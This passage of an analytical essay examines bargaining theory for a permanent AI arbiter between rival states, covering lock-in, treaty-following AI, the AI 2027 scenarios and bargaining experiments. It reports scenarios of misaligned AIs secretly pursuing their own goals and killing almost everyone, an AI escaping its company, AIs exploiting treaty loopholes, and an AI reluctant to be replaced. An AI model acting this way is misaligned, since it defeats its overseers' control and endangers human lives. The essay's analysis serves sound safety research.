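Freezing the shares completely has a different weakness. A will attack now unless it gets at least 56, and B will attack later unless it gets at least 48. These add up to 104, more than the 100 available, so any fixed share that satisfies A today will leave B with a reason to fight once it has grown. The promise that B couldn't make credible by itself is now credible only if the arbiter will be able to defeat or punish B when B is strongest.

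With two equal periods, A is tempted to attack only if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) object to explanations that rely on such shifts, arguing that large, rapid economic shifts are exceedingly rare. If A declines slowly, it loses little by delaying an attack for a year, and B can compensate it as the decline proceeds.

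AI could make rapid shifts in power more common. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects AI systems to gain some abilities in sudden jumps and thinks they may improve themselves at an accelerating rate. He is writing about conflict between AIs and humans, and argues that the two sides would struggle to agree on terms that both expect to become outdated. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence, and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them succeeds. Nobody has yet observed AI cause such a shift between states, so these predictions are mostly extrapolated from how AI has developed so far.

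Goldstein's remedy is to cap improvements in AI capabilities. For an arbiter's builders, this would mean slowing shifts in power so that the parties' shares could adjust gradually.

### The case against freezing

Under a frozen split, B, the rising party, receives 24 units a year less than it would by bargaining afresh, for as long as the arbiter lasts. Most of the people who bear this loss may not have been born when B's leaders agreed to it. Those leaders might accept it to avoid an immediate attack, but after the danger has passed, their successors will see only the loss. Members of an international organisation can at least press for a revision of their founding vote shares, whereas parties to an arbiter that nobody can leave may have no such opportunity.

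A frozen arbiter also preserves mistakes made at the founding. Suppose both parties put A's chance of winning at 0.8 when it is really 0.7. B then gets 26 units a year instead of 34. The right to leave doesn't help B, because 26 is still better than the 24 it would get from a war. If the parties bargained afresh, they could correct the error as soon as they noticed it.

The shares may also preserve the imbalance that produced them. Powell finds the same commitment problem when states bargain over something that affects their future bargaining power, as with Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Computing power and energy also affect future bargaining power. If A gets 66% of the world's computing power every year, A can use it to build better AI than B, and B's chance of winning may never reach 0.6. The arbiter would then appear to track the balance of power accurately, although it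 had helped to maintain that balance.

### When a rising party can hold out for more

B has the best chance of making its future strength count before it signs. If it expects to grow stronger, it can refuse a permanent 34 and propose that the parties keep bargaining year by year, which would give it an average of 46 over the two equal periods.

In the original example this threat fails, because A would average 54 if B waited but expects 56 from attacking. B can therefore ask for at most 44 in a permanent deal. If the parties compare a permanent deal with an immediate war and split the savings equally, B gets 34, the same as if nobody expected it to grow, because A can attack before it does.

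B can hold out if A would lose too much by attacking. Suppose a war would destroy 60 of the 100 units, as one between nuclear powers might. A then expects only 28 from attacking now. If the parties bargain afresh in each period, A gets 58 and then 46, an average of 52. A will therefore let B wait, and B can refuse any permanent share below 48, its own average from waiting.

But if B mistakenly signs for 42, the equal split based on today's odds, the right to leave will never help it, because even a war B was certain to win would give it only the 40 units left afterward. When war is this destructive, the founding split is as hard to change under an arbiter that either party can leave as under one that neither can, so B needs an explicit right to renegotiate.

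Doubt about B's growth also makes waiting safer. If a war would destroy 20 units, as before, and both parties think B has only an even chance of growing, then A expects an average of 60 from bargaining in each period, which is better than attacking, and B expects 40. B can therefore hold out for a permanent share of 40. Holding out remains possible unless the probability of B's growth is above five sixths, in which case A would rather attack. A party that boasts about its prospects could therefore provoke its rival into attacking. Tomasik's advice that a growing movement shouldn't settle early is good only for movements whose rivals can't crush them first.

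B's position after the founding depends on what it can reopen. If B can only accept the arbiter's terms or fight, the arbiter can hold it to 48. If B can suspend the arrangement without fighting, so that neither party receives its share until they agree again, B can demand 58. Ligon and colleagues describe one way to discourage such a suspension, in which a party that breaks the agreement goes straight to the worst terms it would still accept. The other party then has no reason to reopen the talks, because it is already getting the most it can.

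### Fixed goals for millions of years

An arbiter that nobody can leave has to stay loyal and dominant for as long as the deal is supposed to last. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that this would be technically feasible if artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It argues that institutions staffed by such AI could, with high probability, pursue almost any fixed set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

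One example from Finnveden and his co-authors is essentially an arbiter, which they see as a possible solution to the commitment problem Fearon described.

They argue that past institutions failed for reasons that needn't apply to AI. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of every god but Aten, and the old religion gradually returned after his death. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because it lost a war. AI systems don't age, and an institution could keep copies of them all over the world. If it also had no serious military rival, only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy it.

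The argument depends on several conditions. Somebody must first solve the alignment problem, at least well enough to give human-level AI the intended goals. Finnveden and his co-authors think this is easier than the usual alignment problem, because a dominant institution could ban competing AIs and test its own for as long as it liked.

The AIs' goals must then stay the same while they learn about a changing world. To check for drift, the institution could restart an original copy whenever a hard case came up, or have many copies judge it separately and take a majority vote. An arbiter's weights are only a few numbers, which are easy to preserve, but the meaning of "A's utility" would be harder to preserve after A's government, borders and population had all changed.

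The arbiter must also remain dominant, which means preventing anyone else from building a force of similar strength. If B rose, it might become able to defeat A, but the arbiter would have to keep B from becoming able to defeat it, if necessary by watching B closely and limiting its weapons.

The authors are fairly confident about preserving information and defending a dominant institution, and somewhat less confident about alignment and drift. They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve that by giving up growth and new technology altogether. Over billions of years, they think the most likely cause of failure is an encounter with an alien civilisation.

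They don't claim that anyone will or should build such an institution. They suggest it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. It could also start out stable enough to last a few decades and be made more stable as its founders became surer of what they wanted. A and B could use this idea to protect a procedure for revising the weights instead of the weights themselves, but A would then have to trust that B couldn't use the procedure to reopen the bargain.

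In a 2022 forum thread about the argument, also called *AGI and Lock-In*, the economist Philip Trammell asked how much storage it would take to protect data from errors for a billion years. Finnveden estimated that 25 times the original amount would be enough, with five copies of every bit in each of five places. Trammell wondered whether this burden would weaken a civilisation that had to compete with others. Finnveden replied that protecting all data this way would be a serious handicap, but protecting only a few crucial files would take few resources.

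Wei Dai raised a harder problem in the same thread. He imagined a civilisation devoted to producing pleasure, whose AIs find a convincing argument for a more efficient way to produce it. If the argument convinces them only because of a flaw in their reasoning, they will start producing something else while believing it is pleasure. A majority vote wouldn't catch the mistake, since every copy has the same flaw. An arbiter might similarly come to believe that it was serving B's interests when it wasn't.

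Finnveden largely agreed, but thought a competent civilisation that took enough precautions would probably reason correctly in the end. He said that one that cared only about stability could confine most of its AIs to narrow jobs and let none of them do anything resembling philosophy, though he called this a bad idea. Dai doubted that it would work, because developing new technology safely often requires answering philosophical questions. He also thought that how much value lock-in would sacrifice mattered more than whether it was feasible, since a method that lost 99% of the future's potential value would hardly be worth using. An arbiter that avoided every unfamiliar idea might keep A and B's split at 66 to 34 indefinitely, but reject discoveries that would have made both of them much richer.

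## Stating the agreement in rules or in shares of resources

If the meaning of "A's utility" could drift over the centuries, A and B might prefer an arbiter whose job doesn't depend on what either of them wants. They could have it enforce a treaty, or a list of who owns what.

### The two designs in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes how two superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) could end an arms race by designing a third AI to replace them both. The third AI could carry out a compromise between the two sides' interests, or it could be bound to obey an agreed treaty. According to *AI 2027*, nobody could build either version today, but it will be easy once developers can reliably align superintelligences, because the methods that make an AI follow a company's Spec would also make it follow a treaty.

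They expect the replacement itself to be harder, because each side has to check that the other is really switching over. If one side cheats when the work is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as all of its rival's infrastructure. It could hide some data centres that still run the old AI, but the new AI would search for them once it ran most of the country's chips. Cheating therefore gets riskier as the replacement proceeds, but it would carry little of this risk in the first few days, when the parties would need some other protection.

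In one of the scenario's two endings, the United States and China choose the compromise and build Consensus-1 to help both countries, and everyone else, flourish. But the American and Chinese AIs that design it are misaligned, and they compromise between their own goals instead. Consensus-1 inherits those goals and kills almost everyone in 2030. A treaty would not have helped, since the same two AIs would have built its enforcer.

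### The 50/25/25 division

In the 2026 sequel from the AI Futures Project, three AIs bargain over outer space. Elara-3 works for the United States, Agent-4 has escaped from an American company, and Deep-2 has gained control of much of China's military technology. Agent-4 and Deep-2 care little about Earth and offer to leave it to Elara-3 in return for a share of everything else. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, and the other two get 25% each. Elara-3 manages its share for the United States and its allies.

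The scenario acknowledges that Agent-4 and Deep-2 get more than their strength would justify. They would probably lose a war, and shortly before the talks they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. But they have drones, missiles and biological weapons, and Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause. Elara-3 is also risk-averse, which weakens its position, as risk aversion would under Nash's solution. Deep-2 gets two-thirds of the pair's 75% because it has more computing power than Agent-4 and the trust of the Chinese government, which is much more powerful than any country hosting Agent-4.

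We can estimate how bad a war would have to be for Elara-3 to accept these terms as an equal split of the gains. We treat Agent-4 and Deep-2 as one party with a 10% chance of winning all of space, and assume each side values space in proportion to its share, with all of it worth 100 points. Agent-4 and Deep-2 then expect 10 points from fighting and get 75 from the deal, a gain of 65. Elara-3 gets only 25 from the deal, so to gain 65 it must rate a war at −40, which is much worse than peacefully getting no space. This is plausible if the war could kill billions of people.

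The deal also makes a temporary balance of power permanent. The United States has just regained its lead in AI, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 expect it to leave them behind if they wait. They settle while they can still do great damage, and humanity permanently loses three quarters of space. A deal struck a year later might have given the two AIs much less.

### What these scenarios can show

Writing a scenario can reveal practical problems that a bargaining formula leaves out. In the sequel, Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and manufacturing enough chips that can run nothing else takes nearly a year. For the first few months, the treaty's enforcers have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining processors. They then fit large clusters with tamper-resistant devices that let auditors confirm nobody is training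 AI on them, which allows the enforcers to reconnect the processors. Data centres gradually come back online as the new chips arrive. The bargaining models discussed so far omit this dangerous year because they assume that an agreement takes effect at once.

The scenarios are much weaker evidence about what would happen. The sequel's main author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it protected the interests of many nations, and ran into problems with both. He had taken the idea from *AI 2027*, and doesn't know whether he returned to it because he lacked imagination or because it reflects something real. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project found the sequel's rush from upheaval to a grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but took it seriously because similar things happen quite often in tabletop exercises. The same group runs those exercises,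 so they are not very independent evidence.

In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen doubts that the American and Chinese AIs in the original scenario would cooperate, because one is much more powerful and they would find it difficult to negotiate. Unequal power alone needn't prevent a deal, since a weak party can accept a small share. Gatlen also says that an advanced AI might fear that its successor won't share its values. This seems a more serious problem for an arbiter, because the AI would then be reluctant to let Consensus-1 replace it.

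The AI Futures Project hopes that what *AI 2027* depicts won't happen. In July 2026 it instead proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### What rules offer

An arbiter doesn't need either party's utilities to enforce a ban on large training runs, so false reports of them can't affect enforcement. A and B still have to decide privately whether the ban is good for them, but neither has to prove its preferences to the other.

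It can also be easier to check whether someone has broken a rule. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international ban on superintelligence, published a draft agreement between the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* explains that it limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train an AI:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
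|---|---|
| More than 10²² | Needs approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²³ to train an existing model further | Banned |
| More than 10²⁴ in any training | Banned |

These limits are strict, since by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations each. The draft would also require anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, to move it to a monitored facility. Inspectors could then estimate how much training had taken place without knowing what either country wanted. The draft relies on human inspectors, but an arbiter AI could check the same limits.

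Rules can also narrow the arbiter's powers. An arbiter with a blended objective has a reason to intervene wherever it could raise the weighted sum, including in A's tax system or B's schools. One that enforces the limits on training needs to deal only with chips and the people who use them. The parties would also have to limit its methods, because an arbiter told only to prevent violations might decide that the surest way was to confiscate every computer.

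### Law or shared values

The economist Robin Hanson made a broader case for rules in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), where he asks what you would look for if you had to move to another country. He thinks you'd want people who valued your skills, cheap goods that you liked, and safety from theft and violence. He doesn't think you'd choose by checking a survey of the inhabitants' values.

Hanson applies the same reasoning to robots. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want them to be productive and law-abiding, so that both sides can trade. Once they are, humans would be like people who retire abroad, with few skills to sell but savings to protect. Humans could still prosper if the robots respected human property and used the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

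One commenter replied that if engineers can make a robot value obedience to the law, they can give it other values too. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* accepts that shared values would be better in principle. Trading with the world economy is good, but it would be even better if everyone in it wanted above all to please you. However, it is hard to check an AI's values when you can't predict what it would do if it had them. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, but nobody could establish whether its policy on breaks was the best one according to an agreed set of values. This argument is strong when the parties are rivals, because each has reason to suspect the other's engineers of tampering.

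Hanson's argument is weaker for an arbiter in another respect. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with anyone whom others try to dominate. The promise can last even among selfish agents, because anyone who tries to organise a majority against it risks punishment, and potential recruits have to worry that they'll be the next victims. But an agent more powerful than everyone else combined doesn't need to recruit anyone, so it can ignore the law.

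A permanent arbiter would have to be close to that powerful. Hanson's case is therefore a better argument for many AIs that hold each other to a common law than for a single enforcer. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* likewise concedes that values may matter most if the first AI is so powerful that only its programmer has any say. The parties can't rely on outside pressure to keep an arbiter honest, so they have to build it to want to follow the rules, which is again the alignment problem.

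Hanson also argues, in *Chalmers Reply #2*, that enforcing contracts is easier and safer than trying to prove that AIs and all their successors will keep certain benign values. A commenter objected that property is only a social convention. An arbiter meant to last a million years would have to keep following that convention after every human institution that gave it meaning had disappeared.

### AI that follows laws and treaties

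A group of legal scholars wants developers to design AI agents to obey human laws. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes this proposal for agents that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts, and could therefore break the law in the same ways. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before governments entrust agents with power, someone should verify that the agents would refuse illegal orders. An earlier forum post, *Law-Following AI 1*, explains that the agents would follow a defined set of rules written by humans, because following every law seems difficult and unnecessary.

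*Treaty-Following AI* extends the idea to states. Each country's agents would follow its instructions unless that would breach a designated treaty. This is meant to let states commit themselves when they find intrusive monitoring hard to accept or when rivals might exploit loopholes.

If each party ran its own agents under a treaty, the parties would need no joint objective and wouldn't have to agree on weights. If B's economy doubled, B could run more agents and gain influence under the same rules, without renegotiating anything. But B might secretly run agents that ignore the treaty. A would need a way to find them and to respond if B refused to shut them down, and the parties could end up wanting an arbiter to do both.

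One objection to *Law-Following AI 1* was that an AI that followed human preferences would obey any law that was obviously a good idea, so it wouldn't need to be taught the law separately. This has some force when an AI serves one person, but A and B have conflicting preferences, and an AI can't follow both without some way to weigh them.

It may also be hard to make the agents obey. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the technical constraints and whether an AI could bear legal duties without having all the rights of a legal person. The notes to *AI 2027* compare its misaligned AI to a company boss who hires lawyers to invent clever readings of the law that make whatever he does legal. An AI could use such readings to satisfy every written clause of a treaty while defeating the treaty's purpose.

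Research on these proposals is at an early stage. O'Keefe and colleagues call their article a first step that leaves many important questions open. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2025, but Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) is not meant to present a consensus.

### How rules divide power

Rules let the parties avoid stating weights, but every rule still favours some parties over others. Suppose party A has 8 units of computing power and party B has 4, and they are considering four limits.

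| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither may have more than 4 units | 4 | 4 |
| Each must give up half of what it has | 4 | 2 |
| Neither may expand | 8 | 4 |
| Neither may have more than 12 units | 8 now, up to 12 later | 4 now, up to 12 later |

All four rules sound impartial because their wording treats both parties the same. But the first makes the parties equal, the second and third preserve A's two-to-one advantage, and the fourth lets B catch up if it can. A and B therefore have as much reason to argue about which rule to choose as about weights.

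MIRI lists among its precedents the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the American, British and Japanese battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan came to resent its smaller share and gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw.

MIRI's draft contains no such ratio, but it still divides power. The United States and China would run the agreement by unanimous consent, so each could block any fundamental change, however much their relative strength shifted. Countries that joined later might never get the same veto. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but the others could use that time to make sure it had no way to pursue superintelligence. This deliberately weakens the outside option, so a party that grew stronger would have little leverage to demand better terms.

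Some rules also need regular revision. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, in a little over two years a legal run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what takes 10²⁵ today. The draft therefore lets a technical body lower the thresholds, though either the United States or China could veto the change. The body's director could make emergency changes alone, but they would expire after 30 days unless approved.

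Other clauses require judgement from the start. MIRI's draft restricts research that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". Inspectors can count arithmetic operations, but they have no comparable way to measure whether an increase in capabilities is significant. Officials from the countries that signed would have to decide which research qualified, and each would have reason to favour their own country's laboratories.

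No treaty can cover everything in advance. Suppose A and B's treaty regulates chips and weapons but doesn't mention solar power stations in orbit. Suppose also that the options for using orbit have the same utilities as X, Y and Z in the running example, and that A can launch rockets faster than B.

| Default when the treaty is silent | Result | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party may do what the treaty doesn't forbid | A moves first and imposes X | 100 | 0 |
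| Nobody may act without the other's consent | No deal until they agree | 40 | 20 |
| The arbiter decides, counting both parties equally | Z | 70 | 60 |

With the first default, the faster party wins. With the second, A and B have to bargain again and can again use threats. The third fills the gap with a weighted sum, so the parties would have to agree on units and weights, which they had hoped to avoid.

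The arbiter could instead consult the treaty's wording and purpose. *Learning Societal Values from Law* proposes that humans write the rules while AIs learn to interpret them by the methods lawyers use. This would probably settle many minor disputes. But a treaty's purpose is often unclear because its drafters disagreed about it, so the arbiter must choose whose purpose to follow. If its choices are Pareto-optimal, Critch and Russell's theorem implies that some set of weights would produce the same results. A and B could later work out those weights from its decisions, and the party with the smaller weight would have reason to complain.

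### Dividing resources or using them jointly

The parties could also leave values out of the agreement by dividing resources. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, each worth 1 to a party that has it to itself. An equal division gives each party 50. The arbiter could instead use units for something both parties like, such as a vaccine. If this joint use is worth 0.7 per unit to each party, using all the units jointly gives each party 70. If it is worth 0.3, each party gets 30, and both do better with the division. The break-even point is 0.5. Tomasik's staple with paperclips inside is an example of valuable joint use.

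A competent arbiter with a blended objective and equal weights would give out the units separately, because joint use is wasteful at 0.3. But each unit adds the same amount to the weighted sum whoever gets it, so giving all 100 units to A scores the same as splitting them. B would therefore want the division written down.

Unequal power makes it harder to agree on joint use. If A could insist on 80 units in a division, it would reject using everything jointly, which would give each party 70, although B would gain a lot from it. The parties could instead use 50 units jointly and give the other 50 to A. A would get 35 + 50 = 85 and B would get 35, so both would do better than with an 80/20 division. An arbiter with fixed weights could choose this mixture only in a tie. It would use everything jointly if A's weight was between 0.3 and 0.7, and give A everything if A's weight was higher. In this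 case A and B can reach a good compromise more easily by specifying shares than by specifying weights.

Division also works well when the parties want different things. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson considers the fear that other people's rich descendants will outbid yours for houses with sea views. If the others prefer mountain views, their wealth is less of a threat, so you might be better off if they don't share your values. Suppose A and B divide 50 seaside plots and 50 mountain plots equally, but A wants only seaside plots and B wants only mountain plots. Each starts with 25 plots it likes and can swap the other 25 to end up with 50. The arbiter only needs to enforce the swap.

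But if A cares about what B does with its own share, dividing resources doesn't end the conflict. Suppose B uses its land in a way A finds cruel, and A loses half a point for every unit B has. An equal division is then worth only 25 to A. A would now prefer joint use without cruelty, even at 0.3 points per unit, but B would still prefer the division. They could add a rule against cruelty, and A might have to give up some land in exchange.

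### Combining rules, shares and weights

The parties can use rules for some matters and shares of resources for others. In the sequel to *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 enforces both a speed limit on AI development and the division of space, and each AI pursues its own goals within its share.

A and B could guarantee each party 30 units and let the arbiter use the other 40 to maximise a weighted sum. Assuming A's weight is 0.6, the table compares this with an arbiter that controls all 100 units.

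| Value of joint use per unit | Arbiter controls 100 units | Arbiter controls 40 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70, 70 | 58, 58 |
| 0.3 | 100, 0 | 70, 30 |

With the guarantee, each party gets 12 fewer points when joint use is valuable. When joint use isn't valuable, the guarantee keeps B from losing everything over a small difference in weight.

Guarantees could also make both parties more willing to accept a revision clause. Suppose joint use is worth 0.3, and B later becomes stronger and gets its own weight raised to 0.6. Without guarantees, A would fall from 100 points to 0. With them, it would fall from 70 to 30. A can more easily accept a change in the weights when it can lose at most 40 points. The parties would still have to agree on the size of the guarantees, and a party that expected to stay dominant would try to make its own much larger than 30.

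## Bargaining experiments with people and with AI systems

The parties will find it easier to settle guarantees and weights if they agree on what a fair deal is. Since the 1970s, economists have studied which ideas of fairness people use by giving pairs of people something to divide. Computer scientists have run similar tests on AI systems that learned separately how to bargain.

### Equal shares of what?

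Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-person bargaining*, tested Nash's conditions on 60 male undergraduates, who bargained face to face in pairs. Ten pairs had to agree how to split a dollar. Another ten did the same, except that the first player couldn't take more than 60 cents. The last ten divided 60 poker chips, each worth 2 cents to the first player and 1 cent to the second. Pairs that didn't agree got none of the money or chips.

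The table shows what each solution predicts, in cents, if we measure utility in money.

| Task | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Actual deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split a dollar | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| First player limited to 60 cents | 50, 50 | 37.5, 62.5 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Chips worth 2 cents and 1 cent | 60, 30 | 60, 30 | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |

All 30 pairs reached a deal, and every pair with the same task reached the same deal. The results of the second task support Nash's independence condition over the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The results of the third contradict the condition on units, which both solutions share. Nydegger and Owen had expected the players to split the chips equally, but the players split the money equally. Maximizing the equally weighted sum of the two players' money would have given every chip to the first player, for a total of 120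 cents, but the pairs settled for a total of 80.

A defender of Nash could object that his theory is about utility, and that a cent may not be worth the same to everyone. A 1979 experiment, described alongside a newer one in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982), avoids this problem by having players divide 100 lottery tickets. Each player has a personal prize, and someone with 40 tickets has a 40% chance of winning it. If we set the utility of winning at 100 and of not winning at 0, 40 tickets have a utility of exactly 40, just as A's 70 for policy Z came from a lottery between X and Y. Nash's solution is therefore 50 tickets each, however large the prizes are.

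In two of the games, one player's prize was $1.25 and the other's was $3.75. When players knew only their own prize, their tickets differed by less than 3 on average, as Nash's solution predicts. But when they knew both prizes and could divide the tickets freely, the player with the smaller prize got about 35 more tickets than the other. Equal expected winnings would have required a gap of 50. The samples were small (8 and 11 pairs), but the difference was statistically significant.

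This could mean that Nash's solution works when people can't compare their prizes, or that people split equally whatever they can see. Roth and Malouf distinguished between these explanations in their newer experiment, in which students played 184 games dividing chips through computer terminals. In some games, the first player could take two extra chips for every chip the second gave up, so Nash's solution would give the first player 75 chips and the second 37.5. Players who didn't know what the other's chips were worth usually took 50 each. When they did know, and the values differed, most deals fell between equal chips and equal money.

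So the second explanation fits better. If states behave the same way, they may seek equality in something both can count, such as land, computing power or votes, even if it is a poor measure of what each wants.

People don't always insist on equality, though. In another lottery game, one player could have up to a 60% chance of winning and the other up to 30%, and neither player's chance limited the other's. Of 19 pairs, 17 agreed on 60% and 30% rather than an equal 30% each, since lowering the first player's chance wouldn't have helped the second.

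### What each side knows, and when talks fail

In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) looked more closely at how deals depended on what each player knew about the prizes. Two players again divided lottery tickets, which gave one a chance at $20 and the other a chance at $5. Equal expected winnings would give the $5 player 80% of the tickets. Crawford (2013) reports in the lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* that the deals depended largely on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. Players split the tickets close to equally if the $5 player did not know both, but moved more than halfway from an equal split towards equal expected winnings if the $5 player did.

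The players could tell each other about their prizes, but $20 players who knew both prizes usually didn't mention them. Many $5 players suspected unfairness, but most of them still accepted half the tickets. Crawford argues that this doesn't fit the idea that people are just trying to be fair, because the $20 players used secrecy to get a better deal.

He argues that fairness mainly helps people coordinate. Any split of the tickets is better for both players than no deal, and each knows the other would probably give way if pressed. They need a reason to expect the same split, and an idea of fairness that they both recognise gives them one. People seem to prefer equal money if they have the information to work it out, and otherwise choose equal tickets.

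The way a prize is labeled can also affect bargaining. Roth and his collaborators ran a version in which the prizes were chips that players could later exchange for money. Knowing the size of the other side's chip prize, but not its value in money, had little effect. The players split the tickets about equally, even though their strategic position was the same as if they had known each other's money prizes. It may therefore matter whether an arbiter's founders describe a division in terms of people, territory or computing power, even when the underlying choices are the same.

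In half of the conditions in Roth and Murnighan's experiment, both players knew which information each had been given. Talks failed more often in some conditions than in others, and *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford, gives the failure rates.

| Who knew both prizes | Both players knew who knew | They weren't sure who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
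| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

The worst case was when only the $5 player knew both prizes and the $20 player wasn't sure whether the $5 player knew them. The $5 player had a reason to ask for more than half, but the $20 player presumably couldn't tell whether the request was a bluff.

Failures were also more common when both players knew both prizes than when neither did. Players who knew both prizes could each appeal to a different idea of fairness, either equal tickets or equal money. An arbiter's builders need to know a lot about each other's preferences to find good trades, but that knowledge may also give them more to argue about.

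### Claims that can no longer all be met

An arbiter's parties might one day have to renegotiate a division that is no longer possible. Gächter and Riedl created a small version of this problem in a Vienna experiment, reported in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims* (2003; journal version 2005). They put 90 students into pairs and asked them to imagine running two departments of a firm. The student who did better in a general knowledge quiz earned a claim to 1,660 points of salary, and the other earned a claim to 830. A dice roll then cut the salary budget from 2,490 points to 2,050 (about €15) for all but one pair.

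The old claims were no longer binding. The two students had 15 minutes to agree on a new division, and both would get nothing if they failed. Their bargaining positions were the same, so Nash's solution is an equal split if utility is proportional to money.

But the quiz winners got 60.5% on average, and only 11% of deals were equal. The most common deal gave the winner two thirds, in proportion to the old claims. Before the talks, the students had privately written down what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. Even the quiz losers thought on average that the winner should get 61.6%. Almost half of the losers' arguments about fairness in their bargaining messages supported a larger share for the winner.

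Seven of the 44 pairs that bargained for real money failed to agree. Students tended to bargain in line with their private judgements of fairness. Deals took about 12 minutes on average when the winner put the winner's fair share higher than the loser did, and about 7 minutes otherwise. Opening offers were about twice as far apart in the pairs that failed as in those that succeeded. Winners who thought they deserved more still tended to end up with more, even counting the pairs that got nothing.

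These results suggest that old shares can affect a new bargain even after they have lost all legal force. On average, the old claims moved the deal nearly two thirds of the way from an equal split to a proportional one. In the earlier example of a shift in power, A had 66 units, and a fresh bargain after its decline would give it 42. If the founding shares had the same effect there, A would keep about 57 and B would get about 43. B would refuse, because it could expect 48 from a war. But after a smaller shift in power, B might accept most of the old division even if no arbiter forced it to.

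This depends on whether B thinks A earned its share. The students had all taken the same quiz and knew the firm's policy beforehand. A country that got a large founding weight because it had more missiles could hardly expect its rival to feel the same obligation. It might have a better claim if its weight reflected its contributions to building the arbiter, such as chips or electricity.

Gächter and Riedl asked another 22 pairs what would be fair before they took the quiz, when nobody knew who would win. This removed the small difference between the winners' and losers' judgements, but it didn't help the pairs agree. Five of them failed to, and the students' earlier judgements no longer predicted how they bargained. Philosophers sometimes recommend choosing principles of justice from behind such a veil of ignorance. For the parties to an arbiter, this would mean agreeing on principles before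 they know who will be ahead. In this small sample, though, people didn't seem to feel bound by what they had said before the quiz.

### Small stakes, single deals and equal power

In these experiments, a student whose talks failed lost at most a chance of winning $20 or a share of about €15. Governments would have much more to lose from a failed deal over an arbiter, so they might be more willing to compromise. But they would also lose far more by accepting a slightly worse share, and their leaders would have to defend it at home. The students bargained only for themselves, so we can't learn from their results which effect would be stronger.

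The students also had a fixed deadline, and in the computer-based experiments their partners were anonymous. Most deals in Gächter and Riedl's experiment came in the last minute. Rival states have long histories with each other and can usually resume failed talks. This gives them more chances to agree, but it also lets a government build a reputation for toughness by refusing a good offer. The states would create a permanent arbiter only once, so they couldn't learn from earlier attempts as players in repeated games can.

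The biggest difference is in power. In all the experiments above, both players got the same amount if they failed to agree, whereas in the running example one party can expect 40 without a deal and the other 20. The players also couldn't arm before the talks, and Gächter and Riedl even blocked messages that contained threats. The popularity of equal division among students therefore isn't good evidence that a dominant country would accept it. Some people in the laboratory do agree to equal splits that leave them worse off than no deal, but a government would be much less likely to do so when its security was at stake.

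The experimenters also enforced the agreements, which in effect gave the participants a perfect arbiter. The results can therefore show what people would ask such an arbiter to do, but not whether a party that later regretted the deal would try to overthrow the arbiter.

### AI systems with different ideas of fairness

States may leave much of the bargaining to AI systems, and each side would probably train its own. Stastny and colleagues warned that such systems could fail to agree, and they appear to have been the first to test this directly with agents that had learned incompatible ideas of a fair deal.

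Their simplest game is a version of Bach or Stravinsky. Two players want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers, and if they choose different concerts, both get nothing. Suppose Bach is worth 4 to the first player and 1 to the second, while Stravinsky is worth 2 to each. Maximising the total payoff favours Bach, by 5 to 4, while maximising the worse-off player's payoff favours Stravinsky, by 2 to 1. Nash's solution maximises the product of the two payoffs, which favours a coin toss between the concerts. The toss is worth 3 to the first player and 1.5 to the second on average, for a product of 4.5, while either concert alone gives 4.

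If the two players built one system to choose for both of them, it could never send them to different concerts, but they would first have to agree on which of these rules it should follow. The rule that adds their payoffs gives the highest average, 2.5, but the second player gets only 1. Developers face the same problem whenever they train a single model to serve several groups, and they could miss it if they looked only at the average.

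In the second game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. Some coins take both agents to collect, and collecting these gives the highest total payoff but benefits one agent more than the other. Each agent can also collect certain coins alone. A rule that gives weight to equality lets the agent that benefits less sometimes collect coins alone without being punished.

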